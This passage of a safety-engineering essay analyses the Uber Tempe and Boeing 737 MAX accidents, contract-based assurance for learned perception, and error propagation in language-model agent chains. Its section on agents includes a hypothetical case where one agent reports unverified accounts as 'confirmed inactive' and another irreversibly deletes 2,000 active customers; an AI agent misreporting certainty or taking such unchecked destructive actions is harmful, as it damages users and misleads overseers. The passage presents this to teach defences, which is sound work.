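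Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system deactivated it during automated driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with Volvo's system on avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

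### The supervisor's share

The last safeguard in Tempe was the operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

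It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so in STPA terms the managers had feedback they didn't use.

A human supervisor is hard to represent in a fault tree because a person's chance of missing a failure depends on the rest of the system. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting automation failures when those failures are rare. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the supervisor overlooks one in ten of those misses, so that both fail with probability 10⁻⁴. Developers then make the detector ten times better, which leaves the supervisor with almost nothing to do. If the supervisor now overlooks half of the detector's misses, the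 probability that both fail drops only by half, to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and many alarms

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes each began with a wrong sensor reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian flight.

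An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used this reading. Boeing had added it to improve handling at high angles of attack. If the angle exceeded a threshold during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators listed this reliance among nine contributing factors.

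MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high angle of attack. It pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. When the pilots countered with the trim switches, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later because the reading was still high. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. Each correction by the pilots reset MCAS, so the pilots and MCAS kept moving the same stabiliser in opposite directions.

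Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and rated it "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it at once, an assumption that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a wrong sensor reading, so the test pilots didn't experience the other effects of such a reading. On the accident flights, those effects included continuous shaking of the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

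The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew pulled back on the control column within about three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed, but took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening. They then switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The recorded data suggest they switched the electric trim back on shortly before the crash, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

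The severity rating also determined whether one sensor was enough. By the time of the first accident, the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, so a single sensor failure suggests a rate of about one per million sensor-hours. This estimate is rough because it rests on one event, but it is a tenth of the limit for a major failure (10⁻⁵ per hour) and ten times the limit for a hazardous one (10⁻⁷). The design would therefore have passed a fault tree analysis that used the correct sensor rate, because its severity rating relied on a wrong assumption about pilots.

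The investigators still disagreed about the crew's role. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian authorities named the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause of the second accident. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), accepts the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS, but it and the NTSB had asked unsuccessfully for a better analysis of the crew's actions.

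### What broke and what was badly specified

| Part | What it did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's classification software | Kept changing the pedestrian's label | Functional insufficiency |
| Uber's path prediction | Ignored her earlier positions after each change | Worked as specified |
| Uber's emergency logic | Paused for a second, then slowed down gently | Worked as specified |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Stayed off | Worked as specified |
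| Uber's operator | Looked at her phone | Broke the company's rules, which it hardly enforced |
| Angle-of-attack sensor | Reported a much too high angle | Failed |
| MCAS | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Worked as specified |
| Pilots | Didn't stop MCAS for good | Responded differently from Boeing's assumptions |

The sensor was the only hardware that failed, and engineers could have designed MCAS so that a single wrong reading didn't activate it. Uber responded to the crash mostly by changing specifications. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the speed of an impact. Uber also returned to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

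### How much the method finds

The accidents support Leveson's argument that failures alone don't explain accidents, but they are weak evidence for her method, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can draw a control structure that contains its cause. A more traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis, could also have exposed the problem with the 737 MAX. It starts from one component's failure and works out the consequences. An analyst who followed a wrong angle-of-attack reading through the whole aircraft would have found MCAS activation, the shaking column and the disagreeing instruments together. Boeing's simulator tests went wrong because they left out the cause. The approach that Nolte and colleagues recommend, analysing hazardous behaviour first and its causes later, carries the same risk if nobody goes back to check whether the cause has other effects that change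 how people respond.

The introduction to *STPA Primer* mentions evaluations in many academic papers, and the book has a chapter on real systems. But counting the problems that STPA and fault tree analysis each find is a poor way to compare them. The braking example produced twelve unsafe control actions, while the original fault tree had four minimal cut sets. One of the twelve, the planner's failure to request braking, overlaps with events in the tree. The other eleven are new, but several would lead to the same design change. The STPA table also does not show that the detector accounts for 99% of the calculated failures, or that a single dead controller disables both brake circuits.

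A more convincing comparison would give separate teams of similar experience the same unfinished design and the same number of hours to analyse it. Researchers would later check the teams' findings against problems that occurred in testing and service, and count the problems that both teams missed. Without these checks, a method can look thorough because its users write down many variations of a few ideas.

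STPA is useful for learned components because it requires neither a failure rate nor a complete specification. The detector supplies feedback to the planner, and the analyst can consider what happens if that feedback is missing, late or keeps changing. In Tempe, this analysis could have led to a requirement that the planner remain safe when an object's label changes, whatever the reason. Engineers can test such a requirement by changing labels in a simulator, without knowing which images confuse the network. They still need data from the operational design domain to learn how often labels will change on a real road and whether the cause will be darkness or an unusual bicycle.

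### Objections to the method

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't show that an aircraft meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It also can't show a company that can afford only three of twenty improvements which three matter most. Its defenders can reply that a probability for a design mistake or a confused pilot is often a guess. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found that no methods existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB thinks better methods probably exist now, but says they are neither common nor required in certification. This is a good argument against false precision, but the company still has to choose which improvements to fund.

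The result also depends on the analyst. Someone who leaves the factory-fitted brakes out of the control structure won't discover that they are switched off. Fault trees have much the same weakness, but STPA makes some omissions easier to see. A reviewer can check whether every command has an entry under each of the four kinds of unsafe action, or a reason for having none.

This also makes the third step finite, though long. Six commands and four kinds of unsafe action make 24 entries. If the analyst considers each of them on wet and dry roads, by day and by night, with and without a vehicle behind, and in automated and manual driving, there are 384. The fourth step has no such limit, because an analyst can always think of another reason why a planner might brake late. In practice, analysts can stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new requirements, but this is a judgement and doesn't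 prove that they have found everything.

### Using both methods

Engineers can use STPA to find dangerous interactions, remove as many as possible by changing the design, and put the remaining ones into a fault tree. In the braking example, the deliberate pause happens in every emergency, so its probability is 1 and the sensible response is to change the planner. Engineers also need to choose the missing priority rule, such as always obeying the stronger braking request, and then test it with conflicting commands.

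The supervisor and the factory-fitted brakes can become basic events. For a pedestrian whom the detector misses, the minimal cut set then has three members: the detector misses her, the supervisor doesn't take over in time, and the factory-fitted system doesn't brake. With invented probabilities of 10⁻³, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is

10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

STPA shows that the factory-fitted system is off during automated driving. Its probability of not braking is then 1, and the fault tree's result for this kind of failure rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁴.

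Multiplying the probabilities still requires the failures to be independent, but at night all three may have trouble seeing the same pedestrian. The analyst can look for such connections in the control structure, which lists the feedback each controller relies on. The supervisor's 0.1 also needs a stated basis, such as recordings of how long supervisors on long, uneventful shifts look away from the road. If the company later changes the shifts or improves the detector, it has to measure that number again.

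## When component guarantees add up to a system guarantee

After removing every dangerous interaction they know of, engineers still need to show that the car will stop for people. Most of their evidence comes from tests on separate parts, and *contracts* are a way to connect that evidence. A contract states that a component guarantees a property of its output (G) as long as an assumption about its input (A) holds.

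A chain of contracts is sound if the surroundings satisfy the first component's assumption, each guarantee implies the next component's assumption, and the last guarantee implies the safety property. If every component also satisfies its contract, the whole chain has the safety property.

### A chain for the braking car

Suppose the safety property is that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane, provided that the car is driving at up to 15 m/s on a dry road and the pedestrian comes into view at least 30 m ahead. The figures in these contracts are invented.

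| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nothing hides the pedestrian, and the images are usable | Lists her within 0.3 s |
| Planner | The list includes everyone in the lane | Requests braking at 6 m/s² within 0.1 s |
| Brake controller | Requests lie between 0 and 6 m/s² | Commands the matching pressure within 0.05 s |
| Brakes | The command matches the request, and the road is dry | Slow the car at 6 m/s² within 0.2 s |

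The four delays add up to 0.65 s, during which the car travels 9.75 m. It then needs 18.75 m to stop, so it comes to rest after 28.5 m, with 1.5 m to spare.

For the conventional parts, engineers can check both the contracts and the links between them. The controller's input is a number in a small range, so its developers can check the code for every value in that range. The brakes' contract covers only intact brakes, and the fault tree covers the chance that they aren't.

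Writing the contracts down also exposes mismatches. Suppose the controller's full contract assumes that requests never change by more than 1 m/s² between messages, because the controller treats bigger jumps as corrupted data. The planner guarantees only that each request lies between 0 and 6 m/s². In an emergency, the planner's request jumps from 0 to 6, and the controller rejects it. Both components have met their contracts, but the planner's guarantee doesn't imply the controller's assumption. An engineer can see this mismatch by comparing two lines of text.

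### Where the detector breaks the chain

The controller can check whether a request lies between 0 and 6, but the planner can't check whether its list is complete, because a list with a missing pedestrian looks like any other list. The detector's assumption is no easier to check. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector whose accuracy becomes unacceptable when simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. Engineers can argue that the detector is good enough as long as real fog stays below that level. But no instrument in a moving car measures fog on the simulation's scale, so the car would have to estimate it, probably from the same foggy images the detector uses.

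The detector's guarantee is also only statistical. Suppose it gives a wrong output for at most one image in 1,000. At ten images per second, an hour has 36,000 images, and adding up their error probabilities gives

36,000 × 10⁻³ = 36

This sum is an upper limit on the probability of at least one error in the hour. Since no probability exceeds 1, a limit of 36 is uninformative. An hour without an error is practically impossible if the errors are independent, but 999 hours in 1,000 could be free of errors if they all fall in the same bad hours. To keep the sum to 10⁻³ per hour, the detector would need an error probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per image. It would have to process about 108 million independent test images without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence.

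In a closed loop, the figure of one in 1,000 can also stop being true. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people who are more than 10 m away, but 1 in 50 who are closer, because the edge of the image cuts them off. In recordings from human drivers, 1% of the images with people show someone that close, so the average miss rate is 0.12%. If the new planner brakes later than those drivers did, so that 10% of the images with people show someone that close, the rate rises to 0.29% even though the detector is the same. Because the planner affects which images the detector receives, each new version of the planner strictly requires a new measurement of the detector.

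Component guarantees can also fail to add up when developers measure something other than what the next part needs. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for their stop-sign detector. It must find a sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 m, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. They then replace all three with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are real, and how well the detected boxes overlap the true ones.

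A detector that finds 92% of signs and never reports a false one scores 0.92. It passes but violates the requirement to find 95%. A detector can also pass despite errors in distance. Suppose the car estimates how far away a sign is from its width in the image, and a sign 80 m away is 9.4 pixels wide. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still has an overlap score of 0.82, which is usually good enough to count as correct, but the car would estimate that the sign is almost 8 m closer than it is.

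Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold. As worded, this means showing that every box whose overlap is too poor to pass the score also fails the distance requirement. The argument from component to system requires the converse, that every box too far off in metres also fails the score.

Finally, a sound chain can still prove too little. The safety property above doesn't cover the lorry behind the car, so a car that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies it. Paterson and colleagues report a case from software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, it emerged that the software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis hadn't included. The team had to go back to its hazard analysis, because more testing against the existing requirements wouldn't have covered this.

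### Counting obstacles instead of images

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) avoids the useless sum over images. It considers a car driving at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. The car's perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold leaves a buffer, so the system gets several chances to react to each object in time.

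The car hits an object only if every estimate in the buffer is too long. The probability of that can't exceed the probability that any particular one of them is too long, however strongly the errors depend on each other. Therefore

collisions per km ≤ objects per km × P(one chosen estimate is too long)

With fewer than 0.01 objects per km and a probability below 0.001, the car has fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per km. At 54 km/h, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The same 10⁻³ gave a limit of 36 when summed over images, because that sum included errors on an empty road and counted each object many times.

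The method also needs much less data than a road test. Suppose the target is one collision per million km, with 90% confidence, and both true rates are half their permitted values. The two tests then each have an 80% chance of success, one with about 15,900 samples of the perception system and the other with about 26,500 km of data on objects in the road. Demonstrating the same target with a road test would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

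The limit requires so little because it assumes the worst case, which also makes it loose. If the system gets eight independent chances and fails each with probability 10⁻³, it hits an object with probability 10⁻²⁴. If the errors always occur together, the probability is 10⁻³. A car may therefore be safe even if its detector fails this test. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a separate argument for proving a car unsafe, but it assumes independence and would only work for very bad detectors.

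They also treat needless braking as harmless, though they acknowledge that it isn't on a real road. False alarms still have to be summed over images. A rate of one in 1,000 images means an average of 36 false alarms an hour, and each can make the car brake. They propose using a similar argument to limit the frequency and harm of false alarms, but the example doesn't do this. They present the example as a way to teach the method and don't claim that it is realistic.

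### Limiting the error in every state

A *perception contract* limits the detector's output in each situation instead of on average. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a car that follows a lane and another vehicle. Let x be the true state, such as the real distance to the vehicle ahead, and let e be the surroundings, such as fog. M(x) is the set of outputs that the contract permits in state x. R is a set of safe states that the car never has to leave if its controller acts correctly. The contract has two conditions:

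- Conformance: for every x in R and every e under consideration, the detector's output is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the car in R.

If both hold and the car starts in R, it stays there, because every step ends in a state from which the next step is also safe. The detector guarantees exactly what the controller needs, and the result doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. Perception contracts therefore solve two of the problems, the mismatched metric and the changing mix of inputs.

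The true state x can't be observed directly while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. They work out which true states could have produced the detector's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the contract permits readings between 90% and 120% of the true distance, a reading of 24 m could come from any distance between 20 and 26.7 m. The controller then acts as if the vehicle ahead were 20 m away.

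They learned the set of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and detector outputs, and tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used the real detectors. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8% on average.

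In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state had at some point been outside the learned set. These drives violated the theorem's conformance condition, so they don't contradict the theorem. Conformance on new test data was only 91.2%, which at ten readings a second would mean almost one violation per second. The condition can therefore hardly have held throughout many of the successful drives either, and their safety must have come partly from errors that happened to do no harm. The experiment is good evidence that the correction helps, but weak evidence that anyone can establish the guarantee.

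The theorem also requires that an action which is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This makes sense for the distance to the vehicle ahead, at least if nobody is following closely. It doesn't work for the distance from the centre of the lane, which Miao and colleagues use as an illustration. A car at the left edge should steer right, but steering right is wrong for a car near the right edge, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre and so counts as less at risk.

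A missed pedestrian is harder to handle than a wrong distance. If the detector can miss people at any distance, someone could be standing 10 m ahead even when its list is empty, and a car that always acts on the riskiest possibility will never move. The contract therefore has to rule out misses within some distance. If the detector in the braking car never missed anyone within 25 m, the car could continue at 15 m/s whenever the list was empty, because the planner, controller and brakes together need 24 m to stop it. Someone would still have to show that the detector meets this guarantee at dusk.

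*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also treats perception error as a disturbance of limited size, but lets the limit vary from place to place. It reduces each image to a few numbers and uses sample data to fit a limit on the error of those numbers. It then plans a route and a feedback controller together, so that the robot stays within its constraints for every error up to the limit. Because the limit is larger where perception is poor, the planner can avoid those places. In a simulated car park with a heavily obscured patch in the middle, it steered the car around the patch, while a controller that planned as if perception were perfect spent longer there.

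| System | Trials that broke a constraint | Same, planning as if perception were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Simulated quadrotor (drone) | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated humanoid robot, without a camera | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 750 simulated runs. A small wheeled robot also completed three runs in a real office without breaking a constraint, but with so few runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%.

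The 1.6% is another example of the difference between a guarantee and its assumption. The fitting procedure tolerates some outliers, and the limit covered the actual error in 91.4% of randomly chosen states after calibration with 50 samples and in 99% after calibration with 500. A planned drive has 30 steps, so even at 99% the limit would fail at least once in about a quarter of drives if the steps were independent, though most of those failures evidently did no harm.

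Measuring coverage in random states has a subtler problem, because the planner doesn't choose states at random. It tends to choose states where the estimated error is small, which will include some where the estimate is too small. Leeman and colleagues state that the limit is most reliable near the calibration data. A stricter test would measure coverage along the routes the finished planner chooses.

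### Why road tests can't replace the argument

With so many assumptions to defend, it is tempting to forget the parts and test the whole car. But even a billion failure-free hours, already far too many to drive, wouldn't support a limit of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour at 95% confidence. With a constant failure rate, the test must be long enough that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

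T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to accumulate the required hours, and one failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. Any software change that could affect safety would in principle restart the count.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that road testing exposes the public to a still unknown risk. Tests on a closed course avoid this but take just as long, and the course may not resemble real roads. Simulation is faster, but someone has to show that the simulator is accurate enough, which they consider an open question.

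Whole-system tests work for less strict claims. The same fleet drives 7.2 million hours in one month, and a month without failures supports an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on the failure rate under that month's conditions. Such tests can also reveal a hazard that nobody included in the safety property, which a chain of contracts can't do. For the strictest targets, developers also need an argument based on the components' guarantees.

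### How much trust to place in the learned part

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include mathematical proofs, test results and expert judgement. Unlike a chain of contracts alone, it has a place to state assumptions that nobody can prove, so that reviewers can challenge them.

Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), builds such a case for a learned component in six stages. Developers define the component's role and the system's safety requirements, translate these into requirements for the model, justify the data, train the model, verify it with separate data, and check it again after installation. The top claim is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the requirements allocated to it. This claim rests on the explicit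 assumption that the system's safety process has identified those requirements correctly.

AMLAS is therefore a contract with a long justification attached. Paterson and colleagues insist that safety claims only make sense for a particular system, and they want developers to combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole, such as ISO 21448 or SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which covers the wider system and its surroundings. AMLAS has been used in practice, including for a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and another that detects wildfires. But Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example shows why they still list precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

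In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) think that trying to make the learned part trustworthy rarely gives credible assurance. They would spend less effort on that, treat the part as an untrusted black box, and use external monitors to check it while it runs. This approach is attractive when only a learned model can find an answer, such as a complicated delivery schedule, but conventional software can check it.

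For perception, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the guard may need to be a learned model too. They ask for guards that work differently from the main component and are demonstrably more reliable. A guard could be more reliable if it had an easier job, such as detecting any solid object without naming it. If it were simply a more reliable pedestrian detector, developers would presumably use it as the main one.

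Even a good guard doesn't remove the need for evidence about the component. Suppose a car may overlook at most one pedestrian in 10 million. If the guard catches 99% of the detector's misses, someone still has to show that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000. If the safety argument assumes nothing about the detector's reliability, the guard must meet the one-in-10-million limit by itself, which is the original problem again. So the practical disagreement is about how reliable the argument can assume the learned component to be.

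Evidence about each component also leaves some doubt, and these doubts accumulate when the evidence is combined. According to Paterson and colleagues, Burton and colleagues proposed an assurance argument for functions based on supervised learning and examined how uncertainty affects confidence in it. If an argument needs ten claims and has 95% confidence in each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To ensure 95% confidence in the whole argument, each claim needs 99.5%. These figures cover only statistical doubt. It is also uncertain whether the test images represent next winter's roads, and no formula quantifies that uncertainty.

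Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, addresses a more practical problem. Developers who release a new model every week can't rewrite a long document each time. In this framework, each piece of evidence is a machine-readable record of the property, metric, value and context, with a link to the exact version of the component. When a component changes, software finds every claim that depends on it, repeats only the affected checks, and blocks the release if a requirement isn't met.

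The bookkeeping is useful, but Zhao chooses the rules for combining values and doesn't prove them. One suggested rule, which Zhao calls conservative, assigns the lower score to a pair of models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If the pair answers only when both models agree, and they fail on different inputs, it is right just 40% of the time. Another rule averages the accuracy of two document collections, weighted by size, so collections of 8,000 and 2,000 documents with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80 get a combined value of 0.92. But if most users ask about topics in the smaller collection, the accuracy they experience will be closer to 0.80. Both mistakes are familiar from fault trees, where an analyst also has to know how failures depend on each other and how often each input occurs. Automating a composition rule makes it faster to apply, which also speeds up the approval of unsafe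 systems if the rule is wrong. Zhao demonstrates the framework on a single chatbot, as an illustration.

### Components built without a known system

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier has to guess the system's requirements, write the guesses into the contract as assumptions, and leave the vehicle maker to check them. For a brake valve, the assumptions might cover pressure, temperature and supply voltage, all of which the maker can measure.

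Some of a detector's assumptions are just as easy to check. If the supplier tested it with cameras mounted 1.2 to 1.6 m above the road, a lorry maker who mounts the camera at 2.5 m can see that the contract doesn't apply. Developers can also check assumptions about the computing hardware. Paterson and colleagues describe a model that developers train with one software library and run in the vehicle with a lighter one, which stores the network's weights less precisely. They have the developers repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware to find out whether the detector still meets its requirements.

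The assumption that the streets resemble the supplier's test data is much harder to check. A supplier can help by reporting results separately for each condition, so the vehicle maker can reweight them for the intended roads, as in Herd and colleagues' method.

Parts of an argument can also carry over to a new system. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest reusing their limit on distance errors for a cruise control system with the same camera, and their count of objects for other functions on the same roads. Leeman and colleagues would keep the trained perception model in a new environment and remeasure only its error limit. Reuse saves most of the work, and the new measurement covers the part of the contract that depends on where the robot runs.

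A general-purpose language model is the extreme case, since its developers can't know most of the systems that will contain it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that whoever builds a system around one has to consider the model's general weaknesses as well as the hazards of the particular use. Correct output can be hard even to define for these systems, and then the builder has no clear guarantee to write into the contract.

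## Error propagation through language-model agents and their tools

A language model that only writes text can mislead a reader, but one that developers have turned into an agent can also delete data. Software around the model, called the *harness*, gives it a task and a list of *tools*, such as a search engine, a command line or a database connection. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Developers often divide large tasks among several agents that send each other messages.

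The braking car's detector sends the planner a list in a fixed format, but an agent sends free text, in which a guess can look just like a measured fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a search agent that passes on only file excerpts, so the agent writing the repair gets no indication that the search may have been incomplete. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described many failures as output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

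An agent's tools also let it affect much more than the detector can. The detector can affect the car only through the planner, whereas an agent with an administrator's password can change anything the administrator can. The next camera image soon replaces a bad one, but an agent's earlier output stays in its input, sometimes for the whole task. If the agent saves an error to a memory file, the error can return weeks later.

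### From a misread result to a deleted customer

Suppose an online shop has 4,200 customer accounts and wants to delete the 1,200 with no orders in the past two years. One agent analyses the orders, and another works on the database.

| Stage | What happens | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The order system returns 1,000 accounts with recent orders and a note that the list is incomplete | Nothing yet |
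| Task state | The analyst agent overlooks the note and records that only 1,000 accounts are active | The true number is 3,000 |
| Message | It tells the database agent that the other 3,200 accounts are "confirmed inactive" | 2,000 of them are active, and nobody confirmed anything |
| Tool call | The database agent requests the deletion of 3,200 accounts | The request is valid and matches the message |
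| Database | It deletes the accounts and reports success | 2,000 active customers have lost their accounts |

The analyst agent fails when it sends the message, and this failure is an external fault for the database agent. The word "confirmed" makes the fault worse because it presents an inference as needing no further checking. If the database agent then verifies its work by searching for the deleted accounts, it will find none, which shows that the deletion worked but not that the accounts should have been deleted.

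The system could have caught the error at several points. The analyst agent could have noticed the note about the incomplete list, which was still in its input. The database agent could have looked up the last order of five random accounts, which would have had a 99% chance of revealing at least one active customer. A database rule requiring a person's approval for more than 100 deletions would have stopped the request even if no agent had noticed a problem.

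### The arithmetic of long chains

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and no errors are repaired, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions of independence and no repair.

Suppose that in 90% of tasks every step succeeds, and in the other 10% each step has a 90% chance of succeeding. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but about 90% of the 100-step tasks now succeed, because the errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks. As with the detector, the average rate per step isn't enough to predict the result of a sequence.

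Repair changes the result too. Let a be the probability that an agent adds an error to a correct message, and r the probability that it removes an existing one. If e is the share of messages that contain an error, then after the next agent it is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × a

If each agent in a chain adds an error to correct input with probability a and removes an existing error with probability r, the share of outputs containing an error levels off at a / (a + r). For example, if a is 0.05 and each agent passes on an existing error with probability 0.8, then r is 0.2 and the error rate levels off at 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

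| Agents in the chain | Error rate without repair | Error rate with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

The formula treats a message as either right or wrong, and its result depends only on the ratio of a to r. Halving the rate of new errors therefore has the same effect as doubling the rate of repair, and either would lower the share of wrong messages from 20% to 11%. If a message can instead contain several errors, and each agent adds a new one with probability 0.05 whatever the message already contains, the average levels off at 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 errors per message.

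However, correcting a message doesn't restore a deleted account. Suppose a long chain has reached the point where its information is wrong 20% of the time, and it takes an irreversible action at every tenth step. After ten such actions, the chance that at least one was taken while the information was wrong is about 89%. The chain may therefore do damage and still end with a correct report.

### Measuring errors between agents

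In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how false statements change along a chain of agents. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Software split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and another language model's judgement.

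In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The researchers followed claims from one answer to the next and classified 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as false and unchanged, and 7% as false and made worse. Agents also deleted 11% of the claims and "overcorrected" 4% that had been true, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that could retrieve documents was more accurate, at 0.815.

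The fall from 0.42 to 0.27 overstates the effect of revision. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third, so the later models may just make fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test with the models in different orders, the final score averaged 0.33 when GPT-5.3 came last, compared with 0.42 when it came first. Revision therefore seems to account for a little over half of the improvement.

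Jamshidi and colleagues don't label where an error began and match each claim only with the most similar claim in the next answer. Their design includes chains of five and seven agents and deliberately inserted falsehoods, but the results cover only chains of two and three agents, so they can't confirm the formula's prediction that errors level off in longer chains.

In a companion study by one of the same researchers, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents exchanged answers to 1,317 questions over five rounds, and false claims increased by a factor of 1.34. In a network, an agent can receive the same claim from several neighbours that all took it from one source, and treat the repetition as confirmation. A defence that checked claims externally and isolated unreliable agents slowed the growth to a factor of 1.08. The two studies used different questions,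 so they don't prove that the network caused the difference in results, but adding agents evidently doesn't guarantee that errors decrease.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted each error themselves, so they know where it started. They ran the same questions with and without the error, using three language models and six ways of connecting agents. An error in one agent's input reduced average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while the same error in the input shared by all agents reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

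A small calculation shows why the difference can be so large. Suppose three agents work in a chain, and each passes on half of the error it receives. If only the first agent receives an error of size 1, 0.125 reaches the end. If all three receive that error directly, the first passes on 0.5, the second receives a total of 1.5 and passes on 0.75, and the third receives 1.75 and passes on 0.875, seven times as much as in the first case. The shared input is a common cause, so agents can't correct each other's copies of an error they all started with.

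Yu and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to predict how a whole system will respond. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input does, multiply these responses along every path, and add up the paths. This resembles how engineers build a fault tree from its components, except that the responses are sizes rather than probabilities. The method ranked test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, against 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections between agents. Its advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25.

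The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the benchmark that accompanies the method, which has 1,500 questions in ten subject areas. A language model scored the changes in all these tests. Yu and colleagues later checked such scores against two stronger models, but they state that this check doesn't validate the scores behind the main predictions.

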